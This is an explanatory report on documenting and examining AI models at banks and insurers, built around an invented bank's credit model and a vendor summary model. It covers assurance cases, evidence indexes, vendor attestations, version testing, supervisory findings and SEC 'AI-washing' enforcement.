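An examiner can disagree with a single line of this table. One might accept the evidence on the number of defaults but object to an AUC interval that reaches below the limit. Another might search the log for recommendations on larger loans after 17 July, since even one would show that the bank was using the model outside its claim.

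The branch concerns the model in general, so it can't settle whether the bank was right to refuse a particular applicant. To assess that decision, the examiner needs the log entry for the application. *DEMM-Bench* also distinguishes evidence about a system from evidence about one decision.

### How assurance cases work in practice

For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues interviewed nine people who worked with assurance cases, including two assessors at a US certifying agency. Seven valued the clear structure for communication, and one of the assessors said it helped both sides focus on the problem. But large cases were hard to navigate and nearly as hard to keep up to date as the software changed. Some participants also found the format too flexible because a manufacturer could leave out an awkward subject,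 as Larkmoor could have done by never splitting its loans by size.

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 practitioners about how they check cases. The most common methods were review by colleagues, recorded doubts and comparison with checklists, so in practice people combine the structures. The practitioners distrusted methods that calculate a single figure for confidence in the top claim. Their distrust was justified, because two other researchers who tried to reproduce published examples of such methods mostly failed or got implausible results. If a bank's file gives "92% confidence" in a claim like Larkmoor's, the examiner should ignore the figure and read the recorded doubts instead.

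Both studies were small and recruited people who already used assurance cases, mostly through the researchers' own contacts. The DeepMind review is better evidence of what an outsider can find. Its reviewers found that the case didn't define "severe harm", make clear whether it covered the model alone or also its tools and safeguards, or justify how long its conclusion would hold.

The reviewers also looked for real events that contradicted the argument. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers cited the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost over $460 million in 2012 without anyone needing to hide anything, after a faulty software deployment sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

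This took the six reviewers about one day a week each for three months, or roughly four months of one person's work. No bank examiner has that long for one claim. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) adds that some cases run to hundreds of pages and that reviewers usually know much less about the system than its developers do. Larkmoor would do best to write assurance cases that can each be read in an hour, covering the three or four claims on which customers or the bank could lose most. It can put a model card in front and use the checklist once a year to look for omissions.

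### The index

The index is what an examiner opens first. On 1 December 2026 the one for Larkmoor's credit model might read:

| No. | Record | Owner | Date | Version | Author | Reviewer | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model card and inventory entry | Head of lending | 17 Jul 2026 | 3.2 | Lending analyst | Model risk manager | Next version |
| 2 | Accuracy case | Head of lending | 2 Nov 2026 | 3.2 | Lead validator | Model risk manager | 31 Jan 2027 |
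| 3 | Test plan and limits | Lead validator | 9 Dec 2024 | 3.1, 3.2 | Validator | Model risk manager | 9 Dec 2026 |
| 4 | Test report (failed) | Lead validator | 22 May 2026 | 3.1 | Validator | Lead validator | Superseded; kept as contrary evidence |
| 5 | Ledger comparison | Finance director | 3 Jul 2026 | 3.2 | Finance analyst | Internal auditor | With item 6 |
| 6 | Test report | Lead validator | 10 Jul 2026 | 3.2 | Validator | Lead validator | 31 Jan 2027 |
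| 7 | Version and change record | Head of development | 17 Jul 2026 | 3.2 | Developer | Lead validator | Next version |
| 8 | Explanation tests | Compliance officer | 14 Aug 2026 | 3.2 | Validator | Compliance officer | Next version |
| 9 | Monitoring report | Head of development | 20 Oct 2026 | 3.2 | Developer | Developer | 20 Jan 2027 |
| 10 | Planted-error test of underwriters | Head of lending | 30 Oct 2026 | 3.2 | Validator | Internal auditor | 30 Apr 2027 |
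| 11 | Log check | Head of IT | 2 Nov 2026 | 3.2 | IT analyst | Internal auditor | 2 Dec 2026 |
| 12 | Board papers and minutes | Company secretary | 18 Jun 2026 | 3.1 | Company secretary | Board chair | None |

A real index would also give names, since people change jobs, and a link and file hash for each record.

The examiner can see several problems before opening any document. The accuracy case relies on the monitoring report for one of its assumptions, but the same developer wrote and reviewed that report. The test plan expires in eight days. The board last discussed the model in June, when version 3.1 was still in service, so its minutes don't show that directors know about the problem with larger loans.

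Each expiry date needs a reason. The accuracy case, for example, expires at the end of January because by then the validators will have 12-month outcomes for loans made up to December 2025. It should expire earlier if the bank changes the model or a quarterly check breaches a limit. The DeepMind reviewers similarly recommended that a case state which observations would invalidate it.

### What vendors supply and what they withhold

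Larkmoor could build this file because it built the model. For the language model that writes summaries, much of the evidence sits with the vendor. The FSB found that banks often can't see a vendor's training data, the details of its model or what the vendor does with the bank's own data, yet the bank remains accountable for the results. The vendor will usually supply some documents:

| Vendor's document | What it supports | What Larkmoor still needs |
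|---|---|---|
| Test summary | The model did well on the vendor's chosen test | Marked summaries of its own applicants' documents |
| System card | The vendor's stated uses and known limitations | A comparison with the bank's own prompt, documents and permissions |
| Security attestation | The vendor protects its systems and data | Evidence of accuracy from another source |
| AI management certificate | The vendor has a process for managing AI risks | Results for this model |
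| Release notes | The changes the vendor chose to announce | A repeat test of each new version |

Under NIST's guidance, as reproduced on myctrl.tools, firms record how the test conditions differ from those in which they use the system. Larkmoor would record that the vendor's score comes from clean typed documents, while a tenth of Larkmoor's applicants send photographs.

The FSB points out that system cards are rarely written for finance and may not explain how a bank can fit the system safely into its own processes. It suggests that banks, vendors and authorities develop cards for the sector. Some large international banks already send vendors a standard disclosure form, with more questions for riskier uses.

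### Why a security attestation does not show accuracy

The most common security attestation in the United States is a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on a vendor's controls. It always covers security and can also cover availability, confidentiality, privacy and processing integrity. A Type 2 report is stronger because it covers whether the controls worked over a period of months.

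Suppose the accountant checks all 12 of the year's updates to Larkmoor's language model. Each was approved, only authorised staff could install it, and nobody stole any data. But after the October update, the model sometimes reads the year-to-date total on a payslip as monthly pay. The accountant did good work and the report is accurate, but some of the model's summaries are wrong. Even if the vendor had paid for an opinion on processing integrity, the accountant would have tested the vendor's own commitments about processing, which are unlikely to include an error rate on photographed payslips.

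A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, is closer to the subject but still concerns the vendor's organisation. The standard's clauses, which NIST has mapped to its own framework, cover matters such as risk assessment, impact assessment, and operation and monitoring. Two vendors could both follow the required process while one makes material errors in 0.5% of summaries and the other in 5%.

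These documents still have a place in the file. Larkmoor sends the vendor its customers' payslips, and a SOC 2 report is reasonable evidence that the vendor protects them. *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, lists such reports as one of several items for an auditor to examine. In its guidelines for customers, the Alliance recommends checking that the assessor was qualified and independent, and that the assessment covered the controls relevant to the supplier's part in the chain. A report on the vendor's payroll software, for example, would be no use to Larkmoor, even if it found no problems.

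### Repeat tests, notice of changes and audit rights

The bank can always test the vendor's system on its own cases. Besides its random samples, Larkmoor needs a fixed set of 300 applications with confirmed figures, including difficult ones. To compare one version with the next, it runs this set through both:

| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 285 | 10 |
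| Old version wrong | 1 | 4 |

The 289 cases on which the versions agree don't show which is better. If the two were equally good, each of the other 11 would be equally likely to favor either version, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 10 to 1 would be 2 × (1 + 11) / 2^11, or about 1.2%. The new version is probably worse, and Larkmoor has grounds to refuse it. The fixed set should stay hidden from the people who write the prompt. Validators should also replace part of it each year, because applicants' documents change.

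This test is only useful if the bank can run it before the switch. Two underwriters who each spend ten minutes on every new summary need 50 hours apiece, or about seven working days, so a contract that gives five days' notice of changes doesn't leave enough time. Larkmoor might ask for 15 working days' notice and for the old version to stay available until the test is over, so that the bank doesn't have to switch before it has the results.

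The FSB also lists contract rights to access, audit and information, along with terms on data, business continuity and termination. The Treasury-backed framework covers some of the same topics. According to a summary in Illinois Lawyer Now (2026), it has one objective on choosing AI vendors and another on monitoring whether they keep to their contracts.

A right to audit a vendor produces evidence only when the bank uses it. An examiner should ask when the last audit took place, who carried it out and what they found. A large AI provider is unlikely to let thousands of small customers inspect it one by one, so the FSB suggests independent auditors or pooled audits, in which several institutions share the work. Larkmoor should add its own questions to a pooled audit, such as whether the vendor tests updates on photographed documents.

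Vendors can also add AI to a product the bank already uses. Some of the banks in the FSB's case study read release notes to catch new AI features that nobody has approved. The work is tedious but costs almost nothing, and each reading leaves a dated record.

If the vendor won't provide enough information, the FSB suggests extra testing before launch, use limited to low-risk tasks, closer human oversight or stricter approval of certain actions. It calls these controls "sub-optimal" and accepts that a bank may have to turn the product down. It also mentions warranties and indemnities, which could compensate Larkmoor for a loss but would not help an examiner judge whether the summaries are right.

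### Who can certify the file

Larkmoor's internal auditors have the best access. They can trace a figure in the accuracy case to the ledger, ask the validators how they worked and check that nobody changed a date. Examiners read audit reports partly to judge the auditors. *FFIEC Information Technology Examination Handbook* (2024), Unified Compliance's excerpt of that year's federal handbook on software development, has examiners check whether the audit function provides independent and objective assurance. Auditors who helped write the accuracy case can't provide that assurance about it.

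Outside firms are more independent of the bank's managers, but the bank chooses and pays them, and they may also have sold it the controls. KPMG contributed to the Treasury-backed framework, assesses firms against it and helps them implement the controls. KPMG warns in its brochure that some of these services may not be permissible for its audit clients. A bank should apply the same rule to its evidence file and not have a consultancy certify monitoring that it designed.

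Standards bodies are even further removed from the evidence on a particular model. The International Organization for Standardization writes ISO/IEC 42001, but separate firms issue the certificates. These certify that an organisation manages AI as the standard requires, not that version 3.2 of a model predicts defaults on loans under $15,000.

A reviewer who has little contact with the bank has less information to work with. The reviewers of DeepMind's case were independent, but they had little contact with the company and relied largely on what it had published. They had to define severe harm themselves and work without the company's hazard analyses. Larkmoor could get a review that is both independent and well informed by giving an outside reviewer full access, letting that reviewer choose the sample, fixing the fee in advance and sending the report directly to the board.

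What the certifier writes matters as much as who the certifier is. An examiner can use a statement that specifies what the certifier did and did not check, such as "On 12 November we drew all 8,400 loans from the ledger, recomputed the 259 defaults and confirmed the file hash; we did not test how the bank handles larger loans." "We reviewed the evidence file and found it satisfactory" is only an assertion, because it doesn't describe what the certifier checked.

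### Files for small firms

The FSB would let smaller and simpler institutions apply only the practices relevant to them. The 230-objective framework can create more work for a small institution than it appears to. For example, an invented credit union with 15 staff might use AI only in a bought chatbot that directs members to the right form. FTI Consulting thought its own invented bank, which used a chatbot and ChatGPT, could fall under either the Minimal or the Evolving stage, and advised it to choose the more advanced one. If the credit union followed that advice, it would have 193 objectives. At an hour each, they would take one employee more than five weeks.

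That is too much for a chatbot whose worst likely error is sending someone the wrong form. A file of five records would be enough: an inventory entry with the permitted use, the vendor's system card and contract, a test on 30 real questions that staff repeat after each update, a log of complaints, and the name of the person who can switch the chatbot off. The credit union can use the 21 objectives of the Initial stage to check for omissions.

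Small firms can also share the testing. If 30 answers contain no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 10%. If ten credit unions with the same version of the chatbot each check 30 answers and find none, that upper limit falls to about 1% for the group as a whole. One credit union could still have a higher rate, especially if its forms are unusual.

A small lender that uses a bought credit score to refuse people can harm each applicant as much as a large bank can, but it has far less data to test the score with. With 500 loans a year and a 3% default risk, it expects 15 defaults, with a standard deviation of about 3.8. The true risk could be 50% higher or lower than the score predicts, and the lender couldn't tell that error from chance in a single year. More analysis of its own records won't fix this, so it needs the vendor's results from many similar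 lenders, broken down by type and size of loan. It should secure the right to those results in the contract before it signs.

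## Where claims go further than the records

A firm's records can be well organized and still not support everything the firm claims. A documentation gap is the difference between the quality control a firm says it has and the control its records show. A gap doesn't prove the claim false, since a model can be accurate even if nobody has tested it, but an examiner can't credit the firm with a control it can't demonstrate.

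### Eight kinds of gap

Most gaps come from a record that fails one of the five tests described earlier, or from having no record at all. The examples here are invented:

| Gap | Example | Can the firm close it? |
|---|---|---|
| No record | Larkmoor says it tested the language model on payslips in Spanish, but nobody kept the results | Yes, by running the test again |
| Record of another version | The vendor's test report covers its March release, and the bank has used the October release for six weeks | Yes, by testing the October release |
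| Record too old | An insurer cites a fraud test from January 2024; the model hasn't changed since, but the fraudsters have | Yes, by testing on recent cases |
| Test on the wrong population | A bank tested its claims chatbot on questions from staff, and customers ask different ones | Yes, by testing on customers' questions |
| Metric that doesn't answer the claim | A bank says its chatbot gives correct answers and supplies a customer satisfaction score of 92% | Yes, by marking a sample of answers |
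| Policy with no trace of operation | A manual requires a weekly check of the agent's permissions, but there are no results from any check | Only from now on |
| Record written for the examiner | Larkmoor has 30 review notes for September, and staff created all of them the day after the request letter arrived | No |
| Reviewer who was not independent | The vendor's staff marked the summaries in the bank's acceptance test | Yes, if someone else marks the same summaries |

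A new test provides missing evidence for a model's future use but may do little about errors the model has already made. If Larkmoor tests the October release in December and finds that it misreads one payslip in fifty, the bank will know the error rate but will still have to find the applicants whose income the model got wrong during the previous six weeks.

Customer satisfaction scores don't show that a chatbot's answers are accurate, because a customer who gets a confident wrong answer about an overdraft fee may well give it five stars. This is the easiest of these gaps to miss, since the scores are genuine, recent and about the right system.

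### What supervisors found when they looked

Australia's prudential regulator, APRA, reviewed AI at some of the country's largest banks, insurers and pension trustees in late 2025. In a letter to the industry the following April, APRA (2026) reported that assurance was not keeping up with the scale, speed and complexity of the firms' AI. It found that many boards were keen on the benefits but lacked the technical knowledge to challenge management on the risks. They relied too heavily on vendors' presentations and summaries, and didn't look closely enough at problems such as unpredictable model behaviour. A vendor's presentation usually has at least two of the gaps in the table, since the presenter wants to make the sale and the test cases are rarely the bank's own.

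Firms also relied on samples and on tests at a single point in time. APRA considers both ill suited to models that "learn, adapt and degrade over time". Few firms had continuous validation or monitoring that would promptly catch drift, bias or a failed control. APRA is right about one-off tests, because a bank that tests only at launch has no evidence of how the model performed later. But its criticism of samples goes too far, since nobody can have experts read 200,000 summaries, and a fresh random sample every month would reveal a serious decline.

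APRA found limited evidence of contract terms on audit rights, model updates, incident notification or changes in how vendors handle data. Few firms had tested how they would replace a critical AI provider. Staff also used AI tools outside approved controls, and firms often relied on policies or on detecting misuse afterwards instead of technical restrictions.

Many internal audit and risk teams in Australia lacked the skills and tools to assess AI, particularly agents, automated decisions and AI-written code, so they often did their work after the system was already in use. This is a concern for the OCC, whose August policy relies heavily on internal auditors. Australian auditors may not be typical of American ones, but an examiner should still ask who on the audit team has tested a language model before.

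APRA didn't publish the number of firms it reviewed or count how many had each weakness, so "many" and "few" can't be turned into rates. The review covered the largest firms, so it isn't evidence about small ones. The letter is more useful for identifying which weaknesses to look for than for estimating how common they are.

Two years earlier, the country's securities and consumer regulator, ASIC, had published more detail in *Beware the gap* (2024). The 23 banks, lenders, insurers and financial advice firms it reviewed reported 624 uses of AI that affected consumers, as of December 2023. ASIC read the firms' policies and met 12 of the firms, but it did not test the outcomes of individual systems. Governance lagged behind the use of AI at two firms, both relatively small, and was ahead of it at four. Eight firms had a good deal of both, and nine had little of either.

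One firm in the review used a model from a third-party platform to predict whether borrowers would default. About ten months after launch, an internal report to a senior committee noted "incomplete model documentation with missing critical elements" and the lack of a monitoring process. Staff could not explain how the variables affected an applicant's score. The same report described the model as stable but noted that the firm had limited ability to monitor it, so the claim of stability had little support. The firm used the model for several more months before replacing it with a simpler one.

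Another lender had a risk model on an outside vendor's platform. When the vendor recalibrated the scores, the lender noted that "time did not allow for thorough testing" and that nobody had documented the effect of the change. Any earlier test report no longer described the model in use. A third firm required staff to enter every model in a central register, but found while answering ASIC's questions that some were missing.

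Most firms told ASIC that most of their models had a "human in the loop". This could mean that a person made each decision, or that someone handled exceptions, helped train the model or tested it from time to time. Because the claim would be true in each case, an examiner learns very little from it.

The data is now three years old, and generative AI made up only 5% of the systems then in use. ASIC's newer *Open letter to AFS licensees and market participants* (2026) is about cyber security, not the accuracy of models. It does give boards a useful rule that governance "should not rely only on assurances" but needs test results, audit findings, lessons from incidents and independent validation. The letter also cites a court judgment against the broker FIIG Securities, under which firms must be able to show that they manage cyber risk effectively. An Australian firm that treats its AI controls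 differently from its cyber controls would need to explain why.

In the United States, the GAO's May 2025 report focused more on regulators than on firms. GAO staff read guidance and examination documents and interviewed seven regulators, industry and consumer groups, researchers, four deposit-taking institutions and three technology providers. The GAO warns that the interviews don't represent all companies. Its clearest finding was that the federal credit union supervisor's model risk guidance was too narrow and lacked the detail credit unions needed to manage AI models. The supervisor also has no power to examine credit unions' technology suppliers. It generally agreed to improve the guidance, but only Congress can grant it that power.

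One AI provider told the GAO that credit unions using its model had reported a 40% rise in approvals for women and people of colour. The GAO's report properly attributes this claim and presents it as a possible benefit. To check it, an examiner would need each credit union's approval rates before and after it adopted the model, the mix of applicants in both periods, and the number of credit unions that had reported no rise.

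American insurance regulators have so far published more about how their pilot ran than about what they found at insurers. According to the August minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026), the 12 states had met almost weekly and were surveying the companies involved. At the same meeting, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, said that when the agency asks companies about governance, their most consistent answer is that a human is in the loop. Companies mostly say this in conversation, and Imsirovic had not seen much written documentation of it. AM Best has no formal process for collecting such evidence, so these are one analyst's impressions, but they closely resemble what ASIC heard in 2024.

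### Enforcement over claims about AI

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) brought its first two explicit AI cases against investment advisers in March 2024. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over “AI-Washing”* (2024) describes the evidence in both.

Delphia, a Toronto firm that manages portfolios automatically for the public, claimed from August 2019 that its machine learning used clients' data to choose investments. After SEC examiners asked about this, the firm admitted in July 2021 that it had never used the data and had no algorithm that could. It corrected its official brochure a month later, hired a compliance manager and promised to review its other marketing. Yet in a November 2022 press release it still described algorithms that "combine the data invested by its members with commercially available data", and it made similar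 claims until August 2023.

The SEC attributed this to the lack of a clear process for approving advertisements. Several employees and consultants reviewed them, but nobody had defined their responsibilities, and the firm had no policy on social media. Delphia agreed to pay $225,000. An examiner who had checked only the brochure in 2022 would have concluded that the firm had fixed the problem.

Global Predictions, an online adviser in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" but could not produce documents to support the claim. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the company also claimed that its forecasts beat those of the International Monetary Fund by 34%, and it had no documentation for that either. It advertised more than $6 billion of assets on its platform, although it reported no assets under management to the SEC. Global Predictions agreed to pay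 $175,000. According to the SEC (2024), it neither admitted nor denied the findings.

Delphia's claim was false, while Global Predictions lost on at least one of its claims because it could not produce evidence for it. Latham & Watkins' *SEC Announces First Ever Enforcement Actions for AI Washing* adds that the SEC took no position on whether the advertised technology would have counted as AI. The missing evidence was enough because, as Wallace (2024) explains in *'AI washing' meets marketing rule, as SEC fines two advisers*, examiners presume that an adviser had no reasonable basis for an advertised claim if it can't produce support for it. This puts the burden of proof on the firm, which the April guidance on bank models does not do.

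Later in 2024 the SEC settled with another adviser, its parent company, the parent's chief executive and a board member. They had raised nearly $4 million for the business by promoting automated AI trading that did not exist, according to Seward & Kissel (2024).

The Massachusetts case against Earnest Operations, a student lender, is closer to Larkmoor's situation because Earnest used real models to decide who could borrow and on what terms. In Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), the state alleged that the company had failed to test its models for harm to Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants and had failed to reduce the risk of that harm. ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025) reports that the allegations included "knockout rules", which automatically reject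 an applicant on a single ground.

Earnest paid $2.5 million in its settlement with Massachusetts. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) notes that the company must also maintain a detailed governance structure. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Massachusetts AG reaches settlement with student loan company Earnest Operations LLC* (2025) adds that it must report regularly to the state on its compliance. The reports may be the more useful part of the settlement, since they create dated records that someone outside the company will read.

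Two of the newest SEC complaints allege outright fraud, which is still to be proved in court. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes a supposed crypto trading platform whose AI signals allegedly never existed. The people behind it allegedly impersonated advisers at well-known firms and took $12.5 million from more than 300 investors. On 29 October the SEC sued BG Wealth Sharing and DSJ Exchange, which allegedly promised returns of 60% a month from a sham AI platform, raised over $130 million and showed investors forged SEC certificates (Romero, 2026, *SEC alleges fake hedge fund forged seals to steal $130M*). The only good test of such a certificate is to ask the body that supposedly issued it, because a forgery can have the correct date, version and wording.

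Apart from Earnest, these cases are about firms that claimed to have AI but didn't, or couldn't show that they did. That is much easier to prove than that a firm overstated how accurate a working model is or how careful its reviewers are. Larkmoor can therefore learn little from these cases about what would happen if it exaggerated its underwriters' reviews.

The total number of cases the SEC brings has also fallen, from 583 in fiscal 2024 to 456 in 2025 and 348 in 2026, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The agency's leaders reject case counts as a measure of success, but WilmerHale expects them to push staff to do more. Last year's cases included two sweeps against advisers over allegedly misleading Forms ADV, the registration documents in which Delphia had made some of its claims. The enforcement director has also said that staff are looking for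 companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*.

### How an examiner finds a gap

An examiner can start with a claim and check it against the records. Suppose Larkmoor states on its website that "experienced underwriters check every AI summary against the original documents". The examiner needs the training records, the list of summaries, and a log of which documents the underwriters opened. If underwriters opened the bank statement in only 55% of cases, the claim fails, even if every file has a reviewer's name on it.

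The examiner should then look for the same claim elsewhere, including in investor presentations, customer emails and answers to other regulators. Larkmoor could make this easier with a register that lists each public statement about its AI, the record that supports it and the person who approved it. If a record expired or a test failed, staff would know which statements to withdraw. Delphia had no such process and kept repeating a claim for two years after admitting it was untrue.

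Starting from claims will never uncover a system that the bank didn't mention. For that, the examiner picks real decisions and traces each one up to the model version, the validation report, the inventory and the policy. Auditors make the same distinction when they trace from invoices to the accounts to find transactions that the company left out. Say that during an outage in August, Larkmoor's staff scored 3,000 applications with an old spreadsheet that isn't in the inventory. That is 1.5% of the year's 200,000. The chance that a random sample of n files includes at least one of them is

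1 − 0.985^n

or about 60% for 60 files and 95% for 200. The examiner could improve the odds by drawing extra files from days when the main system's log is unusually short.

Comparing board papers with test logs can reveal selective reporting. Suppose Larkmoor requires a new version of the language model to produce 100 summaries without a material error. If the version's true error rate is 2%, it has a 13% chance of passing. If the developers try up to five times with fresh samples, the chance of at least one pass rises to 51%. If the version passed on the fifth try, a board paper stating that "the model passed its acceptance test" would be accurate, but it would leave the directors unaware of the four failures in the log. The examiner should count the attempts as well as read the result, and check that the log has no missing numbers.

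Comparing dates also helps. If directors approved the launch on 3 June and the test finished on 9 June, they can't have relied on its final results.

Finally, the examiner can ask the bank to rerun a test, preferably on cases the examiner has chosen. Suppose the bank reported no material errors in 300 summaries, and the same markers find six in another 300 from the same month. If the true error rate were the same in both samples, each error would be equally likely to fall in either one, and there would be a 1 in 64 chance of all six falling in the second. The first test was probably too lenient, or its sample was not random. Sometimes staff can't repeat the test because nobody can find the test set or knows which prompt the testers used. The original figure then deserves much less weight.

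Imsirovic told the insurance regulators that a monitoring dashboard is weak evidence if it never leads to any change. A company should be able to point to an occasion when a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. An examiner can ask for such an example in the first interview. A real example has a date, a name and a log entry, and staff who have to search for one may not have any.

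Short deadlines make it harder for firms to write records after a regulator asks for them. WilmerHale expects the SEC's new Office of Super Intelligence and Analytics to bring more frequent and more targeted requests, with shorter deadlines. The SEC has also created a post that combines AI and examinations, which may lead to more checks on advertised claims (Nicodemus, 2026, *By creating a new AI and exams position*). A firm that keeps its logs automatically should have little trouble meeting a two-day deadline, but one that writes up its reviews at the end of the quarter may miss it.

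### Paperwork, small firms and trade secrets

ASIC's findings partly support the complaint that documentation duties produce paperwork instead of better models. Twelve of the 23 firms had put at least some of Australia's AI ethics principles into their policies, but in some cases it was unclear how staff were meant to apply them. One firm found that a model was underestimating the risk of a group of customers. It adjusted the settings, which raised the prices it offered that group, while acknowledging that some of them might have qualified for a lower price. The firm could document the problem and the fix, but ASIC saw no evidence that it had considered the effect on those customers.

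The objection is strongest against policies and statements of principle, which staff can write without looking at the model. It is much weaker against test results and logs. Staff can't report how many of last year's borrowers defaulted without counting them, and the count may show that the model is wrong. For example, staff at the Australian lender with the unexplainable default model wrote down for a committee what they didn't know about the model, and the firm later replaced it.

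Testing does burden small firms more, partly because of how sampling works. Larkmoor's two markers take about 100 hours to test 300 summaries, which is 0.15% of its year's total. A lender with 2,000 applications a year needs almost as large a sample, about 15% of its summaries, because precision depends mainly on the sample's size and hardly at all on the number of cases it was drawn from. Per application, the small lender has to do about 100 times as much marking.

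That is a good reason to let small firms share tests or accept a less precise result, but not to exempt them. The two firms in ASIC's review whose governance had fallen behind were both relatively small, and neither was using or developing generative AI, so older and simpler kinds of AI were enough to cause concern. Small firms also tend to buy their models. Four of the 23 firms reviewed got all their models from outside, and such firms depend on what the vendor will disclose.

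Vendors often disclose little about their models. One firm told ASIC that vendors were "hesitant to provide details beyond standard marketing literature" because of intellectual property, and the firm couldn't identify the AI technique behind some of its models. Another firm in the same review held outside models to the same rules as its own. It required suppliers to prove that their models had been independently validated, tested each model itself before use, and had a process for learning about changes and obtaining performance results. Vendors can meet these requirements without publishing their code or training data.

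Secrecy is a reasonable objection to sharing some records, but not all of them. A vendor has an interest in protecting its training methods, and any copy in an examiner's files could leak. Examiners can reduce that risk by reading the most sensitive material on the firm's premises and taking only notes. But the error rate on a bank's own applicants isn't the vendor's secret, and the bank can measure it without the vendor's help. If a contract stops the bank from showing that figure to its regulator, that is a reason to choose another vendor.

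### Whether firms obey documentation duties, and whether it helps

The supervisors' reviews contain some evidence on compliance, most of it discouraging. APRA found that most firms recognised that its existing standards apply to AI, but that few had put governance into practice. In ASIC's review, the firm with gaps in its model register had broken its own rule despite building a system to enforce it. Another firm had introduced a requirement to consider telling customers about AI but had not applied it to models already in use, explaining, "It wasn't in our process then; it is now". Firms seem to apply new requirements more readily to new models than to existing ones, so examiners should pull files on older models too.

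Plans to improve governance often come late. Fourteen of the 23 firms intended to use more AI, and 13 of those were planning to strengthen their governance or had begun to. Only one appeared to have strengthened it before expanding its use of AI.

It is harder to establish whether better records lead to better models. ASIC contrasts the lender that did not test its vendor's recalibration with another whose default model also produced unexpected scores. The second lender noticed the scores during routine weekly monitoring, found and dealt with the cause, and checked whether any customers had been affected (none had). Its records helped it respond. But ASIC chose the pair to illustrate good and bad practice, and a well-run lender may keep better records and build better models without one causing the other.

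A fairer test would compare similar firms before and after a duty takes effect for only some of them. American insurance regulation could provide one, because each state decides whether to use the commissioners' exhibits. Researchers could track the error rates of insurers' claims models in states that adopt the exhibits and states that don't. They would also need error rates from before adoption, which only insurers that already kept good records could supply.
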